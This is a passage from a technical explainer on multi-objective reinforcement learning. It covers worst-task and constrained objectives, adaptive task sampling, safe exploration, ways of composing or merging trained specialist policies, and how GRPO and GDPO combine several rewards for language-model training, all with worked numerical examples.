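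### A hopeless or badly scaled task

The usual objection to worst-task rules is that one task can determine the objective. Suppose the third customer's building is nearly always locked, so even that job's specialist succeeds on only 10 per cent of shifts. One plan scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.08) and another scores (0.2, 0.2, 0.1). The rule ranks the second plan first because its minimum is higher, and two customers lose most of their parcels for a gain of 0.02 on the third. If the building is always locked, every policy has a minimum of 0 and the rule cannot rank them.

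The scale of the rewards also affects a worst-task rule, but in the opposite direction from averaging. When the first customer's machine gives a reward of 2 per parcel, the average favours that customer, whereas a worst-task rule tends to equalize the three values. At q = 0.30, it sends the robot to the first customer on 20 per cent of shifts and to each of the others on 40 per cent. All three values are then 0.4, but the first customer gets half as many parcels as each of the others.

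Normalizing by specialist values, as in the table of specialists' scores, answers much of this. If bᵢ is the value of the baseline, such as a parked robot, each task gets the score

(Vᵢ(π) − bᵢ)/(Vᵢ* − bᵢ)

In the locked-building example, with a baseline of 0, the first plan scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the second scores 0.2, 0.2 and 1, so the first plan now wins. The factor of 2 in the first customer's payments also cancels, so the robot serves all three customers equally often. A task whose specialist does no better than the baseline has no defined score, and the designer should leave it out.

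Normalizing also gives the worst-task rule the same guaranteed minimum as the random draw. With non-negative rewards and baselines of 0, the random draw scores at least 1/N on every task. The policy that maximizes the minimum score therefore also scores at least 1/N on every task, as long as the search includes randomized policies. For the robot, this policy does much better when a good shared plan exists, scoring 0.95 on every job at q = 0.95.

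Two problems remain. A badly trained specialist has a low value, which makes its task look nearly finished when it isn't. And a feasible task can still require large losses on all the others. Suppose one plan gives nine customers 0.9 and the tenth 0.5, while another gives all ten 0.51. The worst-task rule selects the second plan, which gains 0.01 for the tenth customer but loses about 3.5 deliveries per shift on average. A designer who thinks 0.5 is enough for the tenth customer needs a way to specify that minimum.

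### Required values and multipliers

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer name one primary task and set a required value bᵢ for each of the others. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses this form for allocating storage boxes in warehouses where people and robots work together. The usual method attaches a multiplier λᵢ, which is never negative, to each requirement and works with

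V₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ − bᵢ)

where V₀ is the value on the primary task. Training alternates between two steps. The learner finds the best policy for the current multipliers, which is an ordinary problem with a single weighted reward. Then it raises λᵢ if task i is below its required value, and lowers λᵢ if the task is above it. The warehouse paper uses deep Q-learning, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, to find the policy.

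If the robot at q = 0.30 has the first job as its primary task and a required value of 0.3 on each of the other two, the best solution is to draw the first specialist on 40 per cent of shifts and each of the others on 30 per cent. While both multipliers are below 1, the best single policy is the first specialist, which fails both requirements. Once a multiplier passes 1, the best policy switches to that job's specialist, which fails the other requirement. The shared plan would meet both, but no multipliers make it the best policy. Only a mixture of the policies found during training reaches the solution. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* therefore treats the solution as a probability distribution over policies, even though each training step produces a single policy. A designer who keeps only the last policy may end up with one that fails a requirement.

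Requirements can also be impossible to meet together. At q = 0.30, no policy can complete all three jobs with probability 0.5 each, since that would need a total of 1.5 and the highest total is 1. In such cases the multipliers of the failing tasks keep rising, which is hard to distinguish from slow learning. Weighted rewards can reveal the problem. If, for some weights, the highest weighted average reward any policy can achieve is below the same weighted average of the required values, no policy can meet all the requirements. Equal weights show this here, since the highest average is 1/3 and the required average is 0.5. The equation of Park and colleagues also implies that if no choice of weights reveals such a shortfall, some policy meets all the requirements, provided policies may randomize.

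### More practice for tasks that are furthest behind

Required values are also useful when the tasks don't compete for the agent's behaviour. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) give their policy a label for the current task. The tasks may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards, but they share a training budget, and dividing it equally leaves hard tasks with too little practice.

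Each task has a reference return that the agent should reach. If no policy can reach them all, Corrado and colleagues aim to make the largest gap as small as possible. For the robot with impossible requirements of 0.5, this would mean 1/3 on every job and a gap of 1/6 on each. Their method, DRATS, repeats these steps:

1. Draw tasks according to a set of sampling probabilities, equal at the start, and run the current policy on them.
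2. Estimate the gap on each task, as the reference return minus the policy's return, divided by the reference return minus a random policy's return.
3. Move the sampling probabilities towards values proportional to e^(η·gap), where η controls how strongly the largest gap counts.
4. Keep each probability above a small minimum, then train the policy on the new runs.

With η = 3 and gaps of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the target probabilities are about 80, 13 and 7 per cent. The minimum keeps the agent from forgetting tasks it has already learned.

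Corrado and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, each task's gap averaged over training is at most ε above the smallest possible worst-task gap. Halving ε takes about four times as many rounds. The guarantee covers the average of all the policies from training, so it applies to a policy drawn at random from them but not to the last one. It also assumes that the learner's total loss stays close to that of the best fixed policy, whatever the sequence of tasks. Simple gradient methods satisfy this when the losses are convex, which they generally aren't when the policy is a neural network. Most of the experiments use PPO, a more data-efficient training algorithm that the proof doesn't cover.

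The experiments are nevertheless encouraging. On six simulated locomotion tasks, DRATS was the only method to learn both of the hardest, which involve a four-legged ant and a humanoid. It gave the ant 40 to 70 per cent of the sampling probability for the first 50 million steps. The other methods gave it about 30 per cent and made no progress on it. These results are averaged over 20 training runs. Three of Meta-World's ten robot-arm tasks accounted for most of the difference in performance, and on these DRATS passed the final returns of equal sampling after only 6 million steps. On a set of 50 robot-arm tasks, DRATS gave the hard ones two to three times as much sampling probability as the other methods did and achieved much higher returns on them.

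A rival method that also put hard tasks first did worse on the arm tasks. It dropped a task abruptly once the agent had solved it, and the agent then forgot the task and had to relearn it. In a small gridworld, Corrado and colleagues gave each task a separate network so that learning one task could not help another. The agent still learned fastest with DRATS, so in that test the advantage of DRATS came from how it divided practice among tasks.

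The objection about hopeless tasks also applies here, because the references come from training and not from specialists. On the robot-arm tasks, the reference starts at the highest conceivable return, 5,000, and switches to the best return so far only once the agent succeeds more than half the time. An impossible task would keep the reference of 5,000, have a gap near 1 and keep getting the largest share of practice. The moving-body tasks have no measure of success, so their reference is the best return so far. An agent stuck on a plateau may then appear to have closed the gap, and DRATS gives that task less practice when it needs more.

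### Meeting the requirements while learning

Policies usually violate the requirements at some point during training with multipliers. This is harmless in a simulator, but not when a robot learns in a working hospital. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that these violations can be avoided under certain conditions. Their agent has to balance several rewards and keep several costs within limits. The rewards, costs and transition probabilities are unknown at the start, but the agent is given one policy that stays strictly within every limit, along with that policy's expected costs. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the limits.

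In CSTRL, a designer chooses how much each reward matters, and the method returns one policy for that choice. The agent receives no task label. CSTRL uses a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarization, and its reference for each reward is the best value that any safe policy can reach. This is close to normalizing by specialist values, except that the specialists must be safe and CSTRL must estimate their values while it learns.

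CSTRL chooses a policy for the next episode using high estimates of the rewards, which encourage the agent to explore. It then computes the new policy's highest plausible cost. If this exceeds the limit, the agent chooses at random before the episode between the new policy and a known safe one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1, the safe policy costs 0.2 and the new policy might cost as much as 1.8. Choosing each with probability one half keeps the expected cost to at most 1. As evidence accumulates, the cost estimates become more precise and the agent uses the safe policy less often.

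"Zero violation" here means only that the expected cost, averaged over the coin toss and the environment's randomness, stays within the limit. In the example, the agent may still follow a policy with an expected cost of 1.8 on half of its episodes. A hospital that cannot accept even one such episode needs a different kind of guarantee.

Li, Shu and colleagues state their constraints as limits on cost, but a minimum value for a task can be written the same way. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an episode has H steps, and the cost at each step is 1 minus the task's reward. Then keeping the total cost at or below H − bᵢ is the same as keeping the task's value at or above bᵢ. The theorem therefore guarantees every task its minimum both during and after learning, provided that the designer already has a policy that exceeds all the minimums. Choosing a specialist at random could serve as this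 policy. For the robot, it has a value of 1/3 on every job, which exceeds a minimum of 0.3.

The margin in that example is only 0.033. The bound on how far the returned policy falls short of the best safe one grows with (H/margin)², where H is the number of steps. For a shift of 60 steps, this factor is over 3 million, before counting the terms for the number of states and actions. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so a small bound would require impractically many. Li, Shu and colleagues report no experiments that test whether the method does better in practice.

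They also weaken the assumption about the known safe policy. If its costs are unknown, the agent first runs it repeatedly to estimate them, and still breaks no limit. If no safe policy is known but one exists, the agent has to find it by trial. It can exceed the limits while searching, but the total excess stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of later episodes. All the proofs require finitely many states and actions, so they don't cover policies that act on camera images or text.

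## Combining policies that have already been trained

Most of the methods so far train a new policy for each way of combining the rewards. Ten tasks have 1,023 possible combinations, so this soon takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut is to train one specialist per reward and merge the specialists when someone needs a combination. The designer can average either the specialists' estimates of how good each action is or the weights of their neural networks. Neither average generally gives the same policy as training on the averaged reward would.

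### Averaging action values

An action value, or Q-value, is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Let Qᵢ*(s, a) be the action value on task i when specialist i acts from then on. An agent with N of these functions can compute

Q_avg(s, a) = (Q₁*(s, a) + … + Q_N*(s, a))/N

and take the action with the highest result. This is not the action value of the averaged reward. The earlier proof that averaging rewards and averaging values come to the same thing needed all N expectations to be over the same trajectories. Here, Q₁* assumes that specialist 1 acts next and Q₂* assumes that specialist 2 does, but only one agent will act.

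Because no shared policy beats a specialist on its own task, Q_avg is never below the best action value under the averaged reward. It is too high wherever the specialists would go on to choose different actions. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the error to swapping a maximum and a sum. Q_avg adds up the best return for each task separately, but the agent has to follow a single policy for all of them. The overestimate affects the choice of action only when it differs between actions, and it is often largest for actions that leave every specialist able to pursue its own task.

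### Waiting at the hub

An invented example shows how badly this can go. Three parcels lie at three goals, each two steps from a central hub. The robot can move one step or wait, and once at a goal it needs one more action to collect the parcel, which earns a reward of 1 from that goal's reward machine. With γ = 0.9, a specialist that starts at the hub collects its parcel on the third action, for a discounted return of 0.9² = 0.81.

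If the robot waits for one step, every specialist would collect its parcel on the fourth action, so the averaged action value is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the robot moves towards goal 1, specialist 1 still collects on the third action. The other two would have to come back first and would collect on the fifth, which is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The average is

(0.81 + 0.656 + 0.656)/3 = 0.707

Moving towards either of the other goals gives the same score. So the robot waits, and because waiting changes neither its state nor the scores, it waits forever. If something pushes it one step towards a goal, it returns to the hub, because going back scores 0.729 and going on scores 0.694.

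The best policy for the averaged reward visits the goals in turn and collects the parcels on the 3rd, 8th and 13th actions.

| First action at the hub | Averaged action value | Best value under the averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.729 | 0.471 |
| Move towards a goal | 0.707 | 0.524 |

Both averaged action values are too high, by 0.258 for waiting and 0.184 for moving, and the difference between these errors is enough to reverse the ranking.

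With two goals, the robot moves because moving scores (0.81 + 0.656)/2 = 0.733 and waiting scores 0.729, and it goes on to collect both parcels. With N goals, the robot waits whenever γ is above 1/(N − 1), which is 0.5 for three goals. A higher γ makes the problem worse because it reduces how much a specialist loses by waiting.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* calls a state like this hub an attractor. In its example, two advisors each learn and report action values for their own reward. The agent can stay put, achieve a goal worth r₁ to the first advisor, or achieve a goal worth r₂ to the second. Staying put scores γ(r₁ + r₂), because each advisor's value assumes that the agent will achieve that advisor's goal on the next step, while going for either goal scores only r₁ or r₂. The agent therefore stays put forever if γ is above both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). With equal rewards,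 this happens at any γ above one half. Two goals are enough here because achieving one gives up the other, whereas the robot at the hub can come back for the second parcel. The paper also notes that the combined policy can still fall short of the optimum when there are no attractors.

### Evaluating every reward under the policy the agent follows

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also use one learner per reward. An arbitrator adds up the learners' action values and takes the action with the highest total. The difference is in how each learner computes its values. Q-learning assumes the agent will next take the best action for that learner's own reward, while Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the next action the agent actually takes.

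With Sarsa, all the learners evaluate the same policy, so their action values add up to the action value of the summed reward. Russell and Zimdars report that this method reaches a globally optimal policy, while separate Q-learning does not. If the robot always waits at the hub, waiting is now worth 0, because the learners' values are based on the action the robot actually takes next, which is to wait again. Under the best policy, moving is worth 0.524 and waiting once before moving is worth 0.471, so the robot leaves.

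*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* calls this approach empathic planning and the faulty one egocentric planning. It also describes agnostic planning, in which each advisor assumes that later actions will be random. In the example of two goals worth 1 each, with γ = 0.9, random behaviour from the start state is worth about 0.476 to each advisor. Staying put then scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.476 = 0.857 and going for a goal scores 1, so the agent moves. But random behaviour poorly predicts what a competent agent will do later.

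The drawback of empathic planning is that a new combination of rewards requires more learning, because a learner's values are correct only for the current joint policy. However, it keeps a separate value for each reward, so the designer can see which task is losing. Russell and Zimdars add that some learners can use much smaller state and action spaces than those of the whole problem.

### A guarantee for specialists with entropy

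Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, keep the shortcut and prove a limit on how much it can lose. Their specialists maximize reward plus an entropy bonus with coefficient α, like the one that Park and colleagues use. The best policy under this objective takes every action with some probability:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The action values include the bonuses the agent will earn later. Haarnoja and colleagues combine specialists by averaging the specialists' action values and applying the same formula to the average.

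They state the proof for two specialists and α = 1, and describe the extension to other cases as straightforward. It measures the disagreement between the specialists in a state by the Rényi divergence of order ½:

D(s) = −2 log Σₐ √(π₁(a | s) π₂(a | s))

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and infinite if they have no action in common.

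A lemma first bounds the best action value for the averaged reward, Q̄*:

Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q̄*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a)

where C(s, a) = γ E[D(s′) + maxₐ′ C(s′, a′)]

The formula for C has the form of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the divergence. C is the value an adversary could earn by steering the agent towards the states where the specialists disagree most.

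The lemma concerns the best possible policy, not the composed one. A theorem then bounds the loss of the composed policy π:

Q̄^π(s, a) ≥ Q̄*(s, a) − L(s, a)

where L(s, a) = γ E[C(s′, a′) + L(s′, a′)]

Here the composed policy chooses a′, so the loss is small if the specialists roughly agree in the states this policy visits and in those an adversary could reach from there.

Suppose there are two actions in every state and γ = 0.9. If one specialist chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6, D is about 0.041, C is nine times that, and L is nine times C, or about 3.3. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for one specialist and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, D is about 1.02 and L is about 83. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a bound of 83 is useless. The proof supports a formula for C with only half the divergence, but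 the lemma as stated omits the factor of one half, so both values of L could be halved. Haarnoja and colleagues call the bound "likely quite loose".

The theorem gives no guarantee without entropy. As α falls to 0, the specialists generally become deterministic, and two deterministic policies that differ in a state have no action in common there. The divergence is then infinite, and so is the bound. This happens at the hub, where the three specialists leave in different directions. With entropy, the robot would at least leave the hub sometimes, but the guaranteed value includes the entropy bonus, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of parcels.

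### Tests on a simulated arm and a real one

Haarnoja and colleagues trained four policies for a simulated arm, each to push a cylinder to a different line on a tabletop. Three were for a left, middle or right position, regardless of how far up the tabletop the cylinder ended. The fourth was for the bottom, regardless of horizontal position. Combining the fourth policy with each of the others gave three target points. The researchers compared soft Q-learning, which uses entropy, with DDPG and NAF, which don't. The table gives the average final distance from the target, first for a policy trained directly on the combined task and then for the composed policy.

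| Target | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12, 0.09 | 0.14, 0.12 | 0.34, 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.09 | 0.15, 0.43 |

The composed soft Q-learning policies did as well as the directly trained ones, within the reported spread, and needed no new data from the environment. Training a policy from the averaged action values was orders of magnitude faster than learning the combined task from scratch. DDPG policies also composed well, although the theorem doesn't cover them. The tasks suit the method because each specialist's reward depends on only one of the two coordinates.

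The second test used a Sawyer, an industrial robot arm with seven joints. One specialist had learned to stack a Lego block on top of another, and a second had learned to avoid an obstacle. Each policy then made ten attempts to stack the block with the obstacle in place. The avoidance specialist never stacked it. The stacking specialist hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the block on three attempts. The composed policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the block on all ten attempts.

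This result is striking, but the sample is small. A robot with a true success rate of 75 per cent would still succeed ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The avoidance specialist was also rewarded for moving towards the target block, so much of the route was already the same for both specialists.

### When any one goal is enough

If the designer wants any one of several goals, the shortcut can be exact. van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, prove this for tasks with deterministic transitions and undiscounted rewards, where all the tasks end in the same set of states and their rewards differ only there. Their agents pay a penalty, scaled by a temperature τ, for deviating from a reference policy. For weights wₖ that add up to 1, the combined action value is

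Q(s, a) = τ log Σₖ wₖ exp(Qₖ(s, a)/τ)

This is optimal for the task whose final reward combines the separate final rewards by the same formula. The proof uses z = exp(Q/τ). In these environments, the best z satisfies a linear equation, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. As τ approaches 0, the formula becomes the maximum of the action values, and the weights no longer affect the result. At the hub, if any one parcel is enough, the maximum is 0.81 for moving and 0.729 for waiting, so the robot moves.

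Taking the maximum of the specialists' values is reliable only when transitions are deterministic. Suppose a robot needs to reach either goal A or goal B. It can jump, which lands it on A or B with equal probability and ends the run, or it can walk towards A and arrive with probability 0.8. Jumping has a value of ½ under each specialist, so the maximum is also ½, which is less than 0.8. The robot therefore walks, even though jumping would always reach one of the goals.

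van Niekerk and colleagues tested the method in a grid-based video game with squares and circles in three colours. The agents saw only the screen image and learned each base task with a separate network. Taking the maximum of the action values for "collect a purple object" and "collect a blue object" gave an agent that went to the nearest object of either colour, without further training. When the researchers combined all three colours and let the game continue after each pick-up, the agent collected every object.

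Van Niekerk and colleagues also averaged the action values for "blue" and "square" to collect the blue square. This usually worked, but the agent behaved suboptimally near beige squares, which satisfy one of the two tasks and so create a local peak in the average. They offer averaging only as an approximation to AND. These agents were trained without entropy regularization, and the researchers left a proof for that case to future work.

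### Bounds for other combinations

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, supply bounds that hold with or without entropy and with random transitions. They apply the rule that combines the rewards at each step to the specialists' action values as well. For a broad class of rules, the result is a bound on the true optimum from one side:

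- If the combined reward is the highest of the rewards at each step, the true value is at least the highest of the specialists' action values.
- If it is the lowest of the rewards at each step, the true value is at most the lowest of those action values.
- If it is an average with fixed weights, the true value is at most the same average of the action values.

These bounds need no further learning. The bound from the other side requires learning the value of an auxiliary task, which is then subtracted or added. For the plain average, the auxiliary reward for a step to state s′ is γ times the gap between the average of the specialists' maximum action values at s′ and the maximum of their averaged action values there. This reward is 0 if the same action at s′ is best for all the specialists.

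Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the loss of the composed policy. Their bound is finite even for deterministic specialists, which qualifies the remark by Haarnoja and colleagues that no guarantee is possible in ordinary reinforcement learning. But the bound can still be useless. At the hub, the gap is 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081, so each wait earns 0.0729 in the auxiliary task and waiting for ever earns 0.729. The true value of waiting is therefore at least 0.729 − 0.729 = 0, which the designer already knew. The bound on the loss is 6.56, although no policy can earn more than 0.524.

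Adamczyk and colleagues also use the bounds to speed up training on the combined task. They tested this in a small maze where the agent could earn rewards on the left side or along the bottom, and they penalized the learner whenever an estimate fell below the specialists' maximum. Over 50 runs, the penalty removed the impossible estimates sooner than the other methods they tried, and agents that stayed within the bound generally reached higher scores earlier in training.

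### Never worse than the best specialist

The designer can get a more useful guarantee by averaging a different set of action values. The designer first evaluates every specialist on every task, which gives N² sets of action values instead of N, and then averages each specialist's action values over the tasks. This average is exact because all the values in it are for the same policy. In each state, the combined policy takes the action with the highest averaged value under any of the specialists.

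This rule is called generalised policy improvement, and van Niekerk and colleagues credit it to Barreto and co-authors. From every starting state, the resulting policy earns at least as much on the new reward as the best policy in the library. Taking the agent's chosen action and then following the library policy that gave it the highest value is worth at least as much as following any one library policy from the start. The same is true at the next step, so choosing again cannot lower the value.

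At the hub, a specialist that goes straight to its goal earns 0.81/3 = 0.27 under the averaged reward, and 0.243 if it waits first, so the agent moves. After it collects the first parcel, the other specialists have the highest values, and it goes on to collect all three. It earns 0.524, the best possible, although the guaranteed minimum was only 0.27.

If the tasks share their dynamics, the N² evaluations can be reused for any other fixed weights, so changing the weights requires no new learning. The guarantee is a floor on the average, so it does not protect individual tasks. It is also limited by the policies in the library, so for the robot with three deliveries it stays at 1/3 no matter how good a shared plan might be.

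### Averaging the networks themselves

With large language models, people often merge the networks' weights instead of their action values. Rewarded Soups trains each specialist from the same base model on its own reward, then averages the specialists' weights. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one specialist.

Averaging models' weights does not necessarily average their behaviour. For example, a toy network that multiplies its two weights outputs 1 with weights (1, 1) and also with (−1, −1), but 0 with their average, (0, 0). Starting from a common base model makes this problem less likely, but Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, warn that if the rewards conflict and the specialist models diverge widely, the merged model may do badly on all the rewards.

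Their remedy is to merge repeatedly. Each specialist trains for m steps, the algorithm averages the weights, and all the specialists continue from the average. If m = 1, this is the same as training on the averaged reward, because averaging the weights after one gradient step each gives the same result as one step along the average gradient. If m is the full length of training, the method is Rewarded Soups.

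Ghari and colleagues prove a bound on how far the merged model's average loss is from the best possible. One term of the bound grows with the square of m − 1, and another is proportional to the mean shortfall of the best shared model, so the bound is tighter when the objectives are compatible. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, so for neural networks the bound can guide the choice of m but is not guaranteed to hold.

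They compared three ways of training on three rewards each, with these average scores:

| Task | Combined reward | Merging once | Merging repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summarizing posts | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

For molecules and DNA, the scores cover only each model's Pareto-optimal outputs. Repeated merging gave the highest average each time, but on molecules its rewards were less balanced than those of either alternative. On summaries, both merging methods had an advantage because the researchers tried seven sets of merging weights and kept the best.

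### Updates that shrink as more agents join

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, identify a problem with merging agents trained by reinforcement learning. They took three agents trained from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: a coding agent, a tool agent that uses software tools, and a memory agent that answers questions about long texts. Reinforcement learning had changed 3.2 per cent of the coding agent's parameters, 46.2 per cent of the tool agent's and 54.3 per cent of the memory agent's.

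Many of these parameters had changed in only one agent. Averaging N models shrinks such a change to 1/N of its size, because the other N − 1 models did not change that parameter. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. Unlike dividing every reward by N, signal dilution changes the policy.

To check that the lost changes mattered, they added only one agent's unique changes to the base model. Performance rose clearly on that agent's own tasks and hardly fell on the others. When they reduced the changes to a third of their size, performance on the agent's own tasks dropped sharply.

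Their method, RAM, treats each parameter according to how many agents changed it:

1. If no agent changed it by more than 0.00001, keep the base model's value.
2. If one agent changed it, apply that change in full.
3. If several agents changed it, apply the average of their changes, leaving out the agents that did not change it.

Suppose only the coding agent changed a parameter, by 0.03. A plain average of three models would reduce that change to 0.01, while RAM keeps it at 0.03. A variant called RAM+ slightly enlarges the changes that only one agent made, to make up for what that agent loses where its changes are averaged with others. The scaling factor depends on the agent's ratio of shared to unique changes and is capped at 1.2. Calculated from the published proportions, the factor is 1.2 for the coding agent, about 1.15 for the tool agent and 1.11 for the memory agent.

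The table averages the four published scores in each area. "Linear merge" adds the agents' changes with fixed weights. DARE randomly drops some changes and enlarges the rest before adding them.

| Model | Coding | Tools | Memory | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.7 |
| Each area's own specialist | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 64.4 |
| Linear merge | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
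| Linear merge with DARE | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.6 |

The losses fit this explanation. Only 6.3 per cent of the coding agent's changes were unique to it, and the linear merge lost nothing on coding. Unique changes made up 40.8 per cent of the tool agent's total and 47.5 per cent of the memory agent's, and the linear merge fell 12 and 8 points below those specialists.

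The advantage over the best earlier method, 1.5 points for RAM and 3.2 for RAM+, is less certain. Yuan and colleagues tried several strengths of enlargement on the same benchmarks and report the one that scored highest, although every strength they tried beat RAM. Some of the tests also appear to be very small. On one tool test, RAM+ scored 70.8 per cent and the specialist 58.3, but all the scores on that test are multiples of 1/24, so the difference may be only three questions.

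RAM took about 75 seconds to merge the three models, whereas joint training would have required running all three environments and their reward models at once. Yuan and colleagues expect parameter changes to conflict more as the number of agents grows. They tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Merging also weakened the smaller model's general instruction-following. RAM+ scored up to 5 points below the base model, and some of the older methods scored more than 13 points below it.

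## Turning several rewards into one training signal for a language model

Merging specialists requires a trained model for each reward. Training one language model on all the rewards at once is more common. The training algorithm then has several scores for each answer and must turn them into a single update to the model's parameters. It can add the scores, normalize them first and then add them, or compute a separate update for each reward and combine the updates.

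### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of this work builds on group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. Older methods such as PPO typically train a second network to help estimate how much better an answer was than expected. GRPO needs no second network, because it compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of G answers.
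2. The reward specification scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. The update makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule stops rewarding the change once a word's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent.

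If two of four answers are correct, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.58. This gives advantages of 0.87 for the correct answers and −0.87 for the others. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Averaging N rewards therefore gives the same updates as adding them, not smaller ones, though dilution still occurs in another form.

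### Adding the rewards first

The usual way to train on several rewards is to add them and run GRPO on the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lose information about how much better one answer is than another. With two yes/no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the right format, each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. In a group of two answers, the totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the advantages (−0.71, 0.71). If the two totals differ by d, each lies d/2 from the mean and the standard deviation is d/√2, so d cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. An answer that scores higher than the other on both rewards therefore gets the same advantage as one that scores higher on format alone.

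With three answers, the signal can vanish altogether. Suppose the first two answers are correct but badly formatted, and the third is wrong but well formatted. The rewards are (1, 1, 0) for correctness and (0, 0, 1) for format, so the totals are (1, 1, 1) and every advantage is 0.

*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for continuous rewards. If the other answers' scores are fixed, an answer's advantage depends only on its own total score, not on how that total is divided among the rewards.

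As with the hospital corridor, a signal of zero is correct if the designer cares only about the total. The collapse is harmful when the designer added the rewards only for convenience and prefers some combinations to others with the same total. The lost difference between (0, 1) and (0, 2) is a separate issue because it affects how strongly the model learns from one prompt compared with another.

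### How much of the signal belongs to each reward

Suppose N rewards vary independently from answer to answer, each with variance σ². Their sum S has variance Nσ². Its covariance with any one reward rᵢ is σ², because the other rewards are independent of rᵢ and contribute nothing. The correlation is therefore

corr(S, rᵢ) = σ²/(σ · √N σ) = 1/√N

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation do not change a correlation, so the same figure applies to the advantages in a large group. The signal's correlation with each reward is 0.5 when there are four rewards and about 0.33 when there are nine.

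When N independent rewards are added together, the other N − 1 act as noise for any one task. The learner then needs roughly N times as many answers to estimate which changes help that task as reliably as it could from that task's reward alone. It would learn the task equally well if 1/N of the answers were scored on that reward alone, so adding the rewards together saves no data compared with dividing the answers among the tasks.

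Summing rewards preserves more of each one's signal when they are positively correlated. If the rewards have equal standard deviations and every pair has correlation ρ, the correlation between the sum and each reward is √((1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N). For four rewards, this is 0.79 at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.16 at ρ = −0.3. When standard deviations differ, the sum preserves less of the signal from rewards that vary less. If one of two independent rewards has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 0.5, the sum has a correlation of 0.97 with the first and 0.24 with the second.

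*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with negatively correlated rewards. The variance of the sum of two rewards is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. When the covariance is strongly negative, the total hardly varies, and GRPO then divides by a standard deviation close to zero.

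For example, four answers might score 0.90, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10 for helpfulness, and 0.11, 0.29, 0.70 and 0.90 for harmlessness. The totals are 1.01, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.00. The differences of a hundredth could easily be scoring errors, but dividing them by the standard deviation, which is only 0.008, gives the first two answers advantages of 1.22 and −1.22. Totals of 2, 0, 1 and 1 would produce the same advantages.

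### Normalizing each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, published their alternative, GDPO, in January 2026. It changes the order of the steps by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation separately for each reward before adding the results. It then normalizes these sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards. Without this last step, training occasionally failed to converge.

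In the group of two answers, totals of (0, 1) still give (−0.71, 0.71) before the final step, but totals of (0, 2) now give (−1.41, 1.41). GDPO also avoids magnifying the scorers' errors in the helpfulness example. The four sums in that example lie between −0.03 and 0.02, and the final step leaves them small as long as most other prompts in the batch have clearer differences.

GDPO does not improve the case of three answers. The correctness rewards (1, 1, 0) become (0.58, 0.58, −1.15), and the format rewards (0, 0, 1) become (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15). The next step adds these values, which gives zero for every answer, and the batch step cannot restore the lost signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues mention that GDPO gives these rewards non-zero advantages, which is true of each reward alone but not of their sum.

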